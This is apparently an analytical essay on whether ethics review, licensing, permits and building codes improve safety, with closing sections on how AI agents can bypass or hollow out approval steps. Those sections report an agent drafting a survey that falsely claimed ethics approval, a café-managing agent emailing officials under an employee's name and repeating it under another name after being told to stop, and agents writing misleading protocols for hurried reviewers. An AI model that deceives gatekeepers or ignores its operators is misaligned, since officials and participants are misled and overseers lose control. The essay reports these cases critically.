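If another team proves the same treatment first, the delay may cost no lives at all.

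The calculation also assumes that review does not change the trial's chance of success. Suppose a board's questions lead to a better design, which raises the chance from 30 to 31 percent, and that after a failed trial it would take someone else five years to prove the treatment. The improvement would save an expected 100 lives (0.01 × 2,000 × 5), about twice as many as the delay would be expected to lose. If the board's changes instead lowered the chance by one percentage point, an expected 100 lives would be lost in addition to those lost to the delay. Whether boards usually improve or weaken trials may therefore matter more than how quickly they work.

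### How much harm would review have to prevent?

The board would have to prevent 49 deaths to offset the 49 that its review is expected to lead to. In a trial with 1,000 participants, that would be about one in 20 of them, more than a board could plausibly save in most trials.

But few trials are this promising. Suppose that only one trial in 100 could lead to such a treatment, and that delaying the other 99 causes no deaths. Delay then causes an average of about half a death per trial. If each trial has 300 participants, review must save the life of about one participant in 600 to offset those deaths. That is still demanding, though not absurd for trials of risky drugs in very ill people.

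Whitney's later book, *From Oversight to Overkill*, argues that ethics review does far more harm than good. As a book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises it, the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. Nobody has measured how many deaths ethics review prevents, and the estimate of how many it causes depends on guesses about which studies would have succeeded. But even if the first figure were ten times too low and the second ten times too high, ethics review would cause more deaths than it prevents.

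Neither the answers to an ordinary survey nor a delay in getting them is likely to affect whether anyone lives or dies, so review mainly takes up people's time. Suppose reviewing a survey takes $3,000 worth of staff and researcher time. If a leak of the answers would do $1,000 of harm to each of 500 participants, review pays for itself if it prevents one leak in every 167 surveys. A board might prevent that many if the surveys ask about crimes or illnesses. If they ask about favourite television programmes, a leak would do almost no harm, so even a perfect review could not prevent $3,000 worth of it.

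A slow or careless review of a drug trial can lead to great harm. Even a good review of a harmless survey can prevent almost none.

### Pearce, Steel and Tsan

Pearce's commentary *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) opened the current dispute in May by arguing that ethics delays cause far more deaths than they prevent, especially among people with fatal illnesses. Board members will not die if a trial starts late, yet they decide what risks are acceptable for people who will. Pearce's example is ALS, a nerve disease that typically kills patients two to five years after diagnosis.

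Pearce wants terminally ill patients to decide for themselves whether a trial is worth the risk. The ethics board would make sure they had clear and complete information. Independent monitors, including patients' representatives, could still halt a trial that was doing harm, and researchers would publish their data as it came in.

Much of Pearce's evidence concerns drug regulators. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that stricter American drug rules had slowed the arrival of new medicines without measurably improving safety. The usual standard limits the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work to 2.5 percent, but another analysis puts the best limit for pancreatic cancer at about 24 to 28 percent, because patients have so little to lose. These findings support the claim that caution can cause deaths, but they are weak evidence about ethics boards, which decide whether a trial may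 start, not whether a company may sell the drug afterwards.

The commentary also cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived about ten months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pearce credits the speed to the US government, which paid for trials and manufacturing to run at the same time and promised to buy the vaccines. The example shows that medical research can move much faster, but it doesn't show that ethics boards had been slowing it down.

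Some people will reject a simple comparison of deaths. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1969 that society should never sacrifice research participants' welfare for the collective benefit. A defender of this view might say that researchers wrong a participant who dies because of their carelessness, but do not wrong a patient who dies of cancer before a drug exists. Pearce replies that refusing to trade one kind of death against the other is itself a choice that can cause deaths. An intermediate position might give a participant's death ten times the weight of a patient's. The board in the invented trial would then break even by preventing five deaths instead of 49.

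Pearce's response in July sets out two critics' objections. Robert Steel shares the frustration with deadly delays but doubts the proposed remedy. Asking patients to judge technical evidence could burden them, and some paternalism is good for people. Wider access to experimental drugs outside trials could also slow the collection of reliable data, which would hurt later patients. Patient councils and more complicated trial designs might add bureaucracy.

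Pearce answers that experts would keep their role and that patients would get the drugs inside trials, which addresses much of the worry about data. Pearce's response to the objection about bureaucracy is less convincing. Pearce calls it "intuitively obvious" that giving patients a say in running trials would only speed them up, but waiting for another group to agree can also slow trials down.

Pearce then imagines a terrorist who infects every member of an ethics board with a fatal disease. The members would surely meet more often and accept more risk. This shows that boards could hurry if they wanted to, but not that they would decide better, because frightened people may also accept a treatment that is useless or shortens their lives. One reason for having a board is that its members have no personal stake in the result.

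Min-Fu Tsan defends the existing system more firmly. According to Pearce, Tsan argues that no data show that ethics review delays trials. In Tsan's view, any past delay came from multiple boards reviewing the same study, and a federal rule requiring a single board has dealt with it. The Right to Try Act of 2018 already lets terminally ill patients seek drugs that have passed initial safety trials. Tsan also accuses Pearce of a "therapeutic misconception", the mistaken belief that research is designed to treat the individual patient. Companies, not boards, write the trial plans, and a participant may be assigned to the group that does not get the new drug.

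Pearce has the stronger argument about whether boards take time. The California and European studies found waits of weeks or months, and the single-board rule does not cover most industry trials. Pearce also says that only a handful of patients a year have used the Right to Try Act, compared with thousands who get experimental drugs through an older FDA programme.

But a stronger version of Tsan's doubt is that a 60-day review may not delay the trial by 60 days. Pearce partly concedes this, calling boards only one "non-trivial contributor" to delay. He still concludes that boards' delays cause more deaths than boards prevent, which nobody can establish without counting both the deaths caused and the deaths prevented.

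Pearce responds to the concern about the therapeutic misconception by arguing that some chance of getting the drug is better than none, and that the patient should weigh that chance. This is reasonable if the drug is more likely to help than to harm. When researchers know too little to tell whether it is, a patient may be better off outside the trial, and a board that delays the trial to ask for more safety data has a reason beyond paternalism.

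### The "Mudd Code" and the argument about ethics creep

The dispute with Steel and Tsan is mostly about dying patients. Morris and colleagues had already made a broader complaint in 2025 that covered surveys and brain scans as well as medicine. They support ethics boards and the principles of the Belmont Report, but argue that boards now try to eliminate all risk.

Evan Morris planned to be the first healthy volunteer in his own study, which involved receiving alcohol through a drip during a brain scan. He wanted his students to watch, but approval came after the semester had ended. The ethics board asked, among other things, how he would obtain consent from himself. Morris and colleagues also describe a participant named Kim, a law graduate who cannot feel touch or pain. She wanted researchers to use her name in their publications, but a board insisted that they call her "AA".

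Their remedy is ten principles called the Mudd Code, after the auditorium where they first presented it. Boards would have to finish every review quickly, with a suggested limit of three weeks. Reviewers would sign their comments, and the public could watch recordings of board meetings. Boards would have to justify each demand under one of the three Belmont principles, and could not reopen scientific questions that other experts had already settled. A "science advocate" on each board would speak for the value of the research.

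The cases are believable, but they come from researchers with a grievance, and we can't tell from them how often boards behave this way. A three-week limit looks ambitious, since the median UK review takes about four weeks and those in California took eight to twelve. Some principles could backfire. For example, reviewers named on every comment might become more cautious because they fear being blamed if a participant is hurt.

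Morris and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Levari and colleagues asked people to judge invented research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, the reviewers widened their idea of what was unethical and went on objecting to about the same share. If real boards do this, they will obstruct more harmless studies as the prospect of review deters researchers from proposing dangerous ones.

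*The Costs of Ethics Creep*, an essay posted in April 2026, argues that review makes social science research more expensive and lowers its quality, so that researchers produce less knowledge and the public has less use for it. The essay adds that review may favour researchers who are good at paperwork over those who are good at research, and may discourage certain topics, methods and attempts to replicate earlier studies. The law professor Todd Zywicki made a similar economic argument in *Institutional Review Boards as Academic Bureaucracies* (2007), which concluded that boards impose costs with little demonstrated benefit.

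The incentives these critics describe are plausible. A board member may face an investigation for approving a study that goes wrong, but not for delaying a good one. Researchers could test the essay's claim about the effects of these incentives by checking whether fields with heavier review repeat fewer studies than otherwise similar fields with lighter review.

Critics of ethics review in the social sciences disagree about whether it is worth keeping. *“Beneficence” and Its Discontents* (Tapscott, 2025) argues that hopes of reforming it are misguided because social research differs from clinical research. *Reforming University Ethics Boards* (Ward and Patihis) supports reform but credits boards with making researchers think about risks, checking that they are competent and insisting on privacy measures. Those checks matter much more for interviews with torture survivors than for a questionnaire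 about voting habits.

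## What studies of licences and permits show

Researchers have counted deaths in childbirth, decayed teeth and storm damage under different licensing and building rules, but nobody has measured how many research participants ethics boards protect. The best of these studies cover an approval step that some places adopted and others did not.

### Midwives, 1900–1940

Around 1900, midwives attended about half of American births, usually in the mother's home. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that attendants often carried on their hands and clothes. In most states anyone could work as a midwife, but between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require a licence.

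Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, compared changes in maternal deaths in states that introduced a licence with changes over the same years in states that had not. They found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births.

The setting suits such a test because a single attendant was usually responsible for the whole birth, whereas a mother's survival in a modern hospital depends on many licensed specialists. Before the laws, deaths in the licensing states were not already falling faster than in other states, so the result does not appear to continue an earlier trend. Deaths from tetanus, and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when licensing began, so a general improvement in hygiene is an unlikely explanation.

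The requirements for a midwife's licence varied widely between states. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor to difficult births. California required a diploma from a recognised school and a pass in the state medical board's exam. Even the easiest licences to get, which often required only basic instruction from a public health nurse, reduced deaths by about 5 percent. The estimated reduction in states that required a diploma is about 13 percent, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

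The licence therefore seems to have worked largely by improving how midwives practised. They learned to keep clean, to interfere as little as possible and to recognise when they needed a doctor. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8 percent and deaths from other causes by about 7 percent, which fits that explanation. Certification may also have helped by keeping out the least competent.

Deaths fell by about 9 percent in larger towns and cities. The estimated fall in rural areas was less than 4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. By many accounts, officials enforced the laws much more strictly in cities.

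The size of the effect is a little surprising. If midwives attended 40 percent of births, a 7 percent fall in all maternal deaths means that about 18 percent fewer of their patients died. But by 1935 midwives attended only 11 to 13 percent of births, so the estimated fall of about 6 percent for the years after 1919 would by then have required licensing to prevent roughly half the deaths among their patients. That is not impossible, since Anderson and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate that replacing untrained attendants with trained midwives cut non-infectious maternal deaths by 46 percent. Still, some other change may have contributed.

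Licensing did not clearly reduce the number of midwives. The number of women who gave midwifery as their occupation in the census rose slightly, if it changed at all. But the census probably missed most of the neighbours and relatives who helped at one or two births a year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped.

The doctors who campaigned for these laws blamed midwives for puerperal fever. Studies from the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too often and came to births after seeing patients with infectious diseases. They may have campaigned partly to get rid of competitors, but the licence still saved lives.

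Licensing can also open a profession to more people. Since 1989, some American states have begun to license midwives who are not nurses, which gives mothers more choice of attendant. Kiser finds that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent in these states, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

### Dentists and tradespeople

By the late twentieth century every American state licensed dentists, but some were much stricter than others. *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, defines a state as heavily regulated if fewer than 80 percent of candidates passed its exam and it made entry hard for dentists licensed elsewhere. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of young Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from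 strict states had no better teeth than the others, but dental care cost more in those states.

This could mean that the stricter exams taught or screened for nothing useful. Or they may have improved the dentists while higher prices kept patients away. Suppose 100 people each have a decayed tooth. With an easy licensing exam, all of them see a dentist, and the dentists miss 10 of the decayed teeth. With a hard one, dentists miss only 5 percent of the decayed teeth they check, but 5 people can't afford to go, so about 10 teeth still go untreated. A comparison of recruits' teeth would find no difference, even though the harder exam had made each visit safer.

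The study also doesn't show what would happen if the licence were abolished, because every recruit came from a state that had one. Anderson and colleagues note the same limit in most modern research on licensing, which measures the effects of slightly tighter or looser rules in markets where nearly everyone is already trained. In one of their examples, making nurse-midwives work under a doctor's supervision had no detectable effect on birth weight or birth injuries. In another, barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs was unrelated to infant deaths, though it was associated with higher prices for children's check-ups.

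The evidence on whether licensing helps consumers is mixed. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) cites a Mercatus Center review of 19 licensing studies. Mercatus is a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation. Three of the studies found that licensing benefited consumers, four found that it harmed them, and the other 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral.

Customers seem to pay little attention to licences when they have other information. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied an American website where people ask for quotes from plumbers, painters and other home improvement workers. Customers could see each worker's price and reviews, and whether the website had verified a licence. Verified licences appeared on the site at different times for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, so the researchers could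 isolate the effect of showing one. Reviews influenced customers' choices more than licences did.

In an earlier version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) also compared states and occupations. Where licensing was stricter, customers received fewer competing bids and prices were higher, but customers did not give better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. These results are only correlations, but they agree with the evidence on dentists.

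Reviews are a poor measure of safety, though. A customer can see whether an electrician arrived on time and left the kitchen clean, but not whether there is a loose connection behind the wall, and will probably have left a five-star review long before it starts a fire. The neighbours upstairs, who would also be at risk, don't write reviews. So the study is good evidence that strict licences add little for painters, whose mistakes are visible, but much weaker evidence about electricians.

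### Building permits and storm damage

A building permit can combine several safety functions. The builder submits plans, the permit office asks for changes, and inspectors visit during the work and can stop it. The building code sets the standard, and the permit gives officials a chance to enforce it.

Hurricane Andrew destroyed about 25,000 Florida homes in 1992 and exposed decades of poor construction. Florida responded with a strict statewide building code, which became law in 2001. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018) analysed ten years of insurance payments and found that the code reduced wind losses by up to 72 percent. They estimate that it saves $6 for each $1 it adds to construction costs.

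That ratio is uncertain. *Building codes pay for themselves in disaster-prone regions*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes a 2017 version of the same study, which estimated that the code reduced losses by 47 to 72 percent. That version also estimated that the code added $3,254 to the cost of an average new home and prevented $10,093 of damage over ten years, or about $3 for each $1 spent. In both versions, the code's benefits far exceed its cost. *Building code economic performance under variable wind risk* reaches a similar conclusion, except where builders use the more expensive option for protecting a house from flying debris.

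*Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) compares homes on the same street in the same California wildfire. A home built in 2008 or later was about 40 percent less likely to burn down than one built in 1990. The improvement appeared abruptly in homes built after the state tightened its building code, so a gradual effect of age would not explain it. Homes of the same ages showed no similar pattern in parts of California not covered by the code, or in other western states, where public campaigns merely encouraged owners to protect their houses.

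The code also protected neighbours, who had no say in how the house was built. A home's chance of burning down fell by about 6 percent if a neighbour less than 10 metres away had built to the code. The published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), confirms that codes help neighbouring homes survive. This is a clear case of an approval step reducing risk to third parties. Leaving the choice to each owner works badly because an owner who picks a cheap wooden roof saves money, while part of the danger falls on the people next door.

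*Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code* (Czajkowski, Simmons and Done, 2017) looked at how much local enforcement adds to the effect of the code itself. It used ratings of how well local offices in Florida adopted and enforced the code, and found that strong adoption and enforcement reduced losses by a further 15 to 25 percent.

*Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), from the Alabama Department of Insurance and Center for Risk and Insurance Research, comes closer to isolating the effect of inspection. Fortified is a voluntary construction standard run by the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety. Specialist evaluators check every item in the standard, and the institute verifies their findings. Some towns had adopted nearly identical rules as law but left ordinary building inspectors to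 enforce them. Both kinds of house were in the path of Hurricane Sally in 2020. The study compares each kind with the nearest conventional houses, excluding damage from falling trees.

| Standard and inspector | Reduction in number of claims | Reduction in payouts relative to premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Roof standard, specialist evaluator | 73% | 72% |
| Roof standard, local building inspector | 34% | 7% |
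| Whole-house "Gold" standard, specialist evaluator | 76% | 67% |
| Whole-house "Gold" standard, local building inspector | 66% | 71% |

For roofs, the inspector seems to have made a very large difference. Shingles hide much of what protects a roof, such as the waterproof membrane over the seams, and an inspector on a routine schedule may not be there before they go on. For whole houses built to the Gold standard, the two kinds of inspection did about equally well, and the researchers don't know why. One possibility is that the towns with the Gold code had better inspectors.

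The comparison has other weaknesses. Owners who seek a Fortified certificate may also look after their houses better. The insurance department had spent millions of dollars promoting the standard, and the institute that runs it gave the study technical support. I trust the exact percentages less than the finding that inspection matters.

A permit can also enforce the wrong rule. Dehring and Halek (2013), in *Coastal Building Codes and Hurricane Damage*, studied homes on the Florida coast after Hurricane Charley in 2004. In some flood zones, homes built after the area joined the federal flood insurance programme had more damage than similar older ones. The federal rules allowed weaker foundations and lower floors than the county's earlier code, so builders who followed them could put up a more vulnerable house. The sample was small (264 properties, according to a summary by the policy group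 NCPA), but this explanation is convincing.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurants need a permit to open, and in most places inspectors return afterwards. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their last inspection. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. The grading scheme became a popular example of how publishing information can protect people.

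In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the case with better data, which did not support the claim that the grades had reduced illness. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards whatever Los Angeles did. Illness also fell in much the same way in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

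Los Angeles was already inspecting its restaurants, so the studies tested only the effect of publishing the results and do not show that hygiene inspection is useless. They also illustrate how easily people can credit an approval system with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Higher scores are weak evidence of safer food, because an inspector may hesitate to give a score that would put a B in the restaurant's window.

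### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Keeping thalidomide off the American market is the most famous success of product approval. The application reached the FDA in September 1960 and went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had just joined the agency. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly ruled that the evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. When reports from Britain linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked for proof that it would not harm a fetus. The manufacturer complained to her superiors. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had discovered that the drug caused birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following spring.

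About 10,000 children worldwide were born with defects caused by thalidomide. The usual count for the United States is 17, including some whose mothers had received the drug in the manufacturer's so-called trials. Kelsey, the reviewer, did not know that it caused birth defects, and no routine test at the time would have revealed this. Her review protected people because it delayed the drug's sale and she had nothing to gain from selling it.

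Congress reacted with the 1962 Kefauver–Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it. Peltzman's 1973 study, which Pearce cites, concluded that requiring proof of effectiveness cost patients more than it saved them. He used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. If the law had mainly kept out useless drugs, the remaining ones should have been better, but he found little sign of this in how doctors and hospitals used them. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

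Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. Thalidomide may have made companies more cautious even without a new law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law did slow innovation, but that Peltzman attributed too much of the decline to it.

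Another reply is that Peltzman used doctors' prescriptions to identify useless drugs, and prescriptions are poor evidence that a drug works if doctors can't tell whether it does. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the FDA later reviewed more than 3,400 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of them ineffective, although many had sold for years. This is strong evidence that doctors needed help, but it doesn't show that the help was worth the delay or loss of useful drugs.

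The FDA kept thalidomide off the market under an older law, though people often cite the drug in defence of the 1962 law. The case supports requiring a company to satisfy a sceptical reviewer that a drug is safe. Peltzman objects to the 1962 law's added requirement to prove effectiveness, so his objection and the argument for safety review could both be right.

### When approval steps improve safety

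Approval can help most when buyers can't see the danger. A woman in labour could not see bacteria on a midwife's hands, and a family buying a house cannot see under the shingles. Where customers can judge the work themselves, as with a painted wall, they learn little from a licence that they would not learn from reviews. But approval does not always help, even when the danger is hidden. Patients can't easily judge dentists, yet stricter exams for dentists did not produce healthier teeth.

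Approval also works better when the gatekeeper knows what prevents the harm. Midwives could learn in an afternoon to wash their hands. To earn California's top fire rating, a roof must survive a test in which a burning piece of wood is placed on it in a strong wind. Ethics boards have no comparable test for how much distress an interview will cause. On the Florida coast, the gatekeepers had a clear standard, but it was worse than the one it replaced. With thalidomide, approval worked even though nobody knew what to test for. Americans were safer because Europeans took the drug first. Waiting can protect people from an unknown danger if the danger is likely to appear elsewhere in the meantime.

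Enforcement and inspection also matter. Midwifery licences had more effect in the cities, where officials enforced them, and the same type of roof performed far better when a specialist had inspected it. A specialist wasn't always needed, since ordinary inspectors were good enough for Alabama's Gold houses.

How things stood before a rule took effect may explain more of the results than any of these conditions. The midwifery laws brought training to women who had none, whereas the stricter dental exams applied to people who had already been through dental school. Tightening an existing rule can also improve safety. Florida and California prevented a great deal of damage by tightening their building codes, which required things most builders had not been doing, such as fitting a fire-resistant roof. A new requirement is unlikely to improve safety if nearly everyone already meets it, or if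 it tests for something that has little to do with the harm.

Even a requirement that works may not be worth its cost everywhere. Baylis and Boomhower calculate that California's wildfire code clearly pays for itself in new homes in the most fire-prone areas, especially where houses stand close together. Rebuilding an existing home to the same standard is worth the money only where the fire hazard is extreme.

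## How AI agents let people avoid approval steps or pass them without real review

An approval step with a clear standard and a thorough inspector protects nobody if people can act without it, or if they can pass it without anyone checking what they wrote. AI agents make both easier, in three ways:

- Replacing the specialist: an agent does work that once needed a professional whose employer insisted on approval.
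- Acting outside institutions: someone with no university, hospital or company behind them uses agents to do what used to take an organisation, so no employer or funder is there to require approval.
- Empty approval: an agent writes an application that looks complete but contains false or thoughtless statements, and the gatekeeper approves it without checking them. Agents can also produce so many applications that reviewers run out of time to check each one.

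Suppose the owner of an online supplement shop wants to know whether frightening messages about illness make people spend more. The owner might once have asked a university psychologist to design the experiment, and the university would have required ethics review. If an agent designs it instead, the owner can avoid review, because the shop has no review rule of its own. A hospital employee with the same idea could also use an agent instead of a psychologist, but the hospital would still expect an application for ethics review. The employee might then have an agent write a protocol that calls the messages "health information", and a hurried reviewer might approve it without reading any of the messages.

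Avoiding review usually requires both an agent that can do the specialist's work and a person whom no institution supervises, but approval without real review can happen even at the best-run university.

### Two research systems that kept ethics approval

Explore Science, a company in Brisbane, has shown that agents can do most of a research team's work. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents that ran an online psychology experiment with 288 people. The agents chose a question about visual memory, calculated how many participants they needed, wrote the recruitment code, analysed the results and produced a 31-page paper. They used ordinary commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The system then used the same data to write two more papers on different questions.

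Each paper took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114. Participants received about $4,500 in total, or roughly $16 each. This brought the cost of the three papers to about $4,840, not counting staff time or building the system. The agents set up the recruitment in 30 seconds for 8 cents, a task that would once have occupied a programmer or a research assistant.

Experts who read the papers found false claims about earlier research, and one paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections. A psychologist would still have improved the papers, but the shop owner wants to know which message sells supplements and doesn't need a paper that would satisfy a psychologist.

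Explore Science kept several checks in place. The Bellberry Human Research Ethics Committee in Australia approved the study, and staff restricted the agents to the tasks and questionnaire that the approval covered. Staff also supplied the experiment, including the consent form. Two experimenters watched for messages from participants while the data came in.

Staff launched the study by hand, too. The agents had prepared a complete draft on Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online studies, and could have published it with one automated request. Wehr and colleagues call the manual step "not technically necessary", but they kept it so that people could check the settings before anyone took part.

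The agents kept to approved tasks in this case because the company wanted them to. Staff gave the system this restriction as guidance, but the system can also run without guidance, in which case the agents choose a field of research themselves. Someone would still need to build the experimental tasks for that field. The system has its own review agents, but they check the methods, the statistics and the writing, so they can't replace an ethics committee.

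Auto-Psych, a system built by researchers at Stanford and Princeton, runs experiments without anyone launching them manually (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026, *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*). Agents write competing theories of a mental process as computer programs. The system picks the questions that would best distinguish those theories, puts the experiment online, recruits people through Prolific and downloads their answers. Other agents look for patterns that the best theory fails to explain and write new theories, and the cycle repeats.

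The system ran 18 short experiments in this way with about 2,000 people. In half of them, participants saw two sequences of coin flips and chose the one that looked more random. In the other half, they guessed which of several items a speaker meant. The researchers then ran a larger follow-up study with 1,108 people to test the theories about speakers.

One Stanford ethics approval covered all the experiments. Agents wrote the code for each experiment from strict templates, and the software added the researchers' consent form. So the agents could change which coin flips people saw, but not the consent form.

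With this arrangement, a board can do its job without seeing each experiment, provided that nothing the template allows could hurt anyone. Coin flips easily meet that condition, but other subjects might not, because the system chooses questions for how well they distinguish between theories, without considering how participants feel. If it were testing theories of grief, the most informative question could also be the most upsetting.

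A template can also repeat a mistake. Because of an error in the coin-flip template, no participant in those experiments saw the trials in random order. This was a scientific problem and hurt nobody, but a similar error in a consent form would have misinformed hundreds of people before anyone noticed.

Both teams show that agents can replace specialists, but neither avoided review. Stanford requires its researchers to get approval, and Explore Science chose to seek it. However, Auto-Psych's code is public, so people who aren't bound by Stanford's rules can download the system.

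### An experiment with no institution behind it

AI Village, a project of AI Digest, is closer to the outsider's position. In 2025 it gave six AI models their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and told them to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents had no ethics approval. They planned to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI, with a design that had 90 variations and needed 126 participants.

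The agents recruited 39 people. Tekofsky recounts in *Research Robots* that the agents then found they had left out the experimental condition. Everyone had answered a survey, but the agents had never assigned people to the versions they meant to compare.

The barriers that stopped or limited the agents were unrelated to research ethics. According to AI Digest's day-by-day log, *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) kept the agents out of the chat service Discord. The forum Hacker News required a confirmation email that never arrived. The survey company Typeform allowed only ten free responses until a staff member paid for an upgrade. One agent emailed more than 25 professors, and almost none responded.

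The two accounts differ on some details. Tekofsky writes that LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter banned one agent, Google's Gemini, but the log lists a sign-in error at LinkedIn and a network block at Reddit. Tekofsky's version is probably more reliable, because an AI model wrote the log's summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors.

Staff, the other check on the agents, stepped in because they worried that the original design would mislead people by promising money, confidentiality and ethics approval that the agents did not have. The agents dropped that design. Several days later, a staff member noticed that the agents were still promising confidentiality, although AI Village is public, and the agents corrected their materials.

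OpenAI's GPT-5 separately drafted a survey that falsely promised payment and claimed that an ethics board had reviewed the study. It never shared the draft with the other agents or any participant.

GPT-5 may have included the claim because real consent forms usually mention an ethics board. Whatever the reason, participants would read that a committee had checked the study and have no easy way to find out that none had. Someone running a study could unintentionally make the same false claim to hundreds of people by asking an agent for a survey and sending it out without reading it closely.

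This draft shows that agents can write such things without anyone asking, but one draft from one project can't show how often they do.

| Gate | Wehr and colleagues | Prystawski and colleagues | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | Held: a committee approved the study | Held: one approval covered every experiment | Absent |
| Information for participants | Held: staff supplied it | Held: software added a fixed consent form | Partly held: agents wrote it and staff corrected it |
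| Decision to launch | Held: staff launched the study | Gave way: software launched each experiment | Gave way: agents sent out the survey |
| Finding participants | Gave way: 288 people through Prolific | Gave way: about 2,000 people through Prolific | Mostly held: 39 people, after several websites blocked the agents |

The projects differ most in how they recruited participants. The agents in AI Village had to find volunteers on websites designed to keep software out, while Explore Science and the Stanford team had connected their agents to a company that accepts automated requests. Auto-Psych also used newer models, but its agents didn't have to solve the recruitment problem that the agents in AI Village failed to solve.

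### What an outsider no longer needs

The shop owner could do what the AI Village agents attempted, and more easily, because a person can open the accounts and solve the CAPTCHAs. At Explore Science's prices, an experiment with 100 people would cost about $1,700, nearly all of it in payments to participants. If a designer, a programmer and a statistician would otherwise have spent a total of 80 hours on it at $50 an hour, hiring them would have added $4,000.

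The owner saves money and no longer deals with three people who might have objected. If each had a 30 percent chance of asking whether anyone had approved the study, there was a 66 percent chance that at least one would ask. With an agent, the question comes up only if the agent raises it. Neither account of AI Village describes an agent suggesting the group seek ethics review before recruiting.

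The outsider usually breaks no rule by going ahead, because the shop's experiment receives no federal money and involves no regulated product. Review used to be likely because the outsider needed practical help from others, and agents reduce that need without any change in the law.

Agents are only part of the explanation, because Prolific and its older rival, Amazon Mechanical Turk, had already made it easy to recruit strangers for online studies. A psychology graduate who could write code could have run an unreviewed experiment years ago. Agents extend this ability to the far larger number of people who can't write code or analyse data. AI can also deliver the experimental treatment, as in the University of Zurich's study on Reddit.

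Nobody seems to have counted the unreviewed experiments that people now run with agents. They would be hard to count, because someone who doesn't apply to a review board and doesn't publish leaves little trace. The cases here show that agents can do the work and that the remaining barriers are weaker than they were, but not that many people have taken advantage of this or that anyone has been harmed.

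### Permits for a café in Stockholm

Most permits come from public offices, and an applicant can't avoid those offices by replacing a specialist with an agent. But an agent can deal with those offices on the applicant's behalf. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, opened a café in Stockholm with human baristas and an agent nicknamed Mona as manager. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, hired the staff and obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating.

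The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Andon's description of how the agent applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. The agent used a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identity most Swedes use for official business. It enclosed a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and the agent later got the permit.

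The police could recognise a bad sketch because it showed a real street. They presumably wanted to know whether people could still get past the tables. It is unclear whether the sketch they accepted came from someone who had looked at the pavement. If it did, the permit office caught a made-up sketch and got the facts. If the agent just produced a more convincing sketch, the office granted the permit without finding out whether people could get past.

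A more serious claim comes from PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which cites a post Andon published on May 4. It reports that the agent sent emails to the city's alcohol licensing department in an Andon employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon told it to stop, the agent did the same under another colleague's name. The passages Willison quotes from Andon's account cover the police permit but not these emails, so this part of the story is second-hand.

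If the report is accurate, the agent undermined one purpose of an application without lying about the café. An official who receives a signed email can assume that the person named has read it and will answer for it. But the two employees had not written these emails, and at least one had not agreed to the use of their name, since Andon had already forbidden it. The second email also suggests that telling an agent to stop is a weak safeguard. A licensing office that checked who was writing would not have to rely on the agent obeying.

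Getting the permits was easier than running the café. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Food permits exist because customers can't see what happens in the kitchen. The baristas had no formal power of approval, but they stopped a dangerous idea that no permit office could have foreseen.

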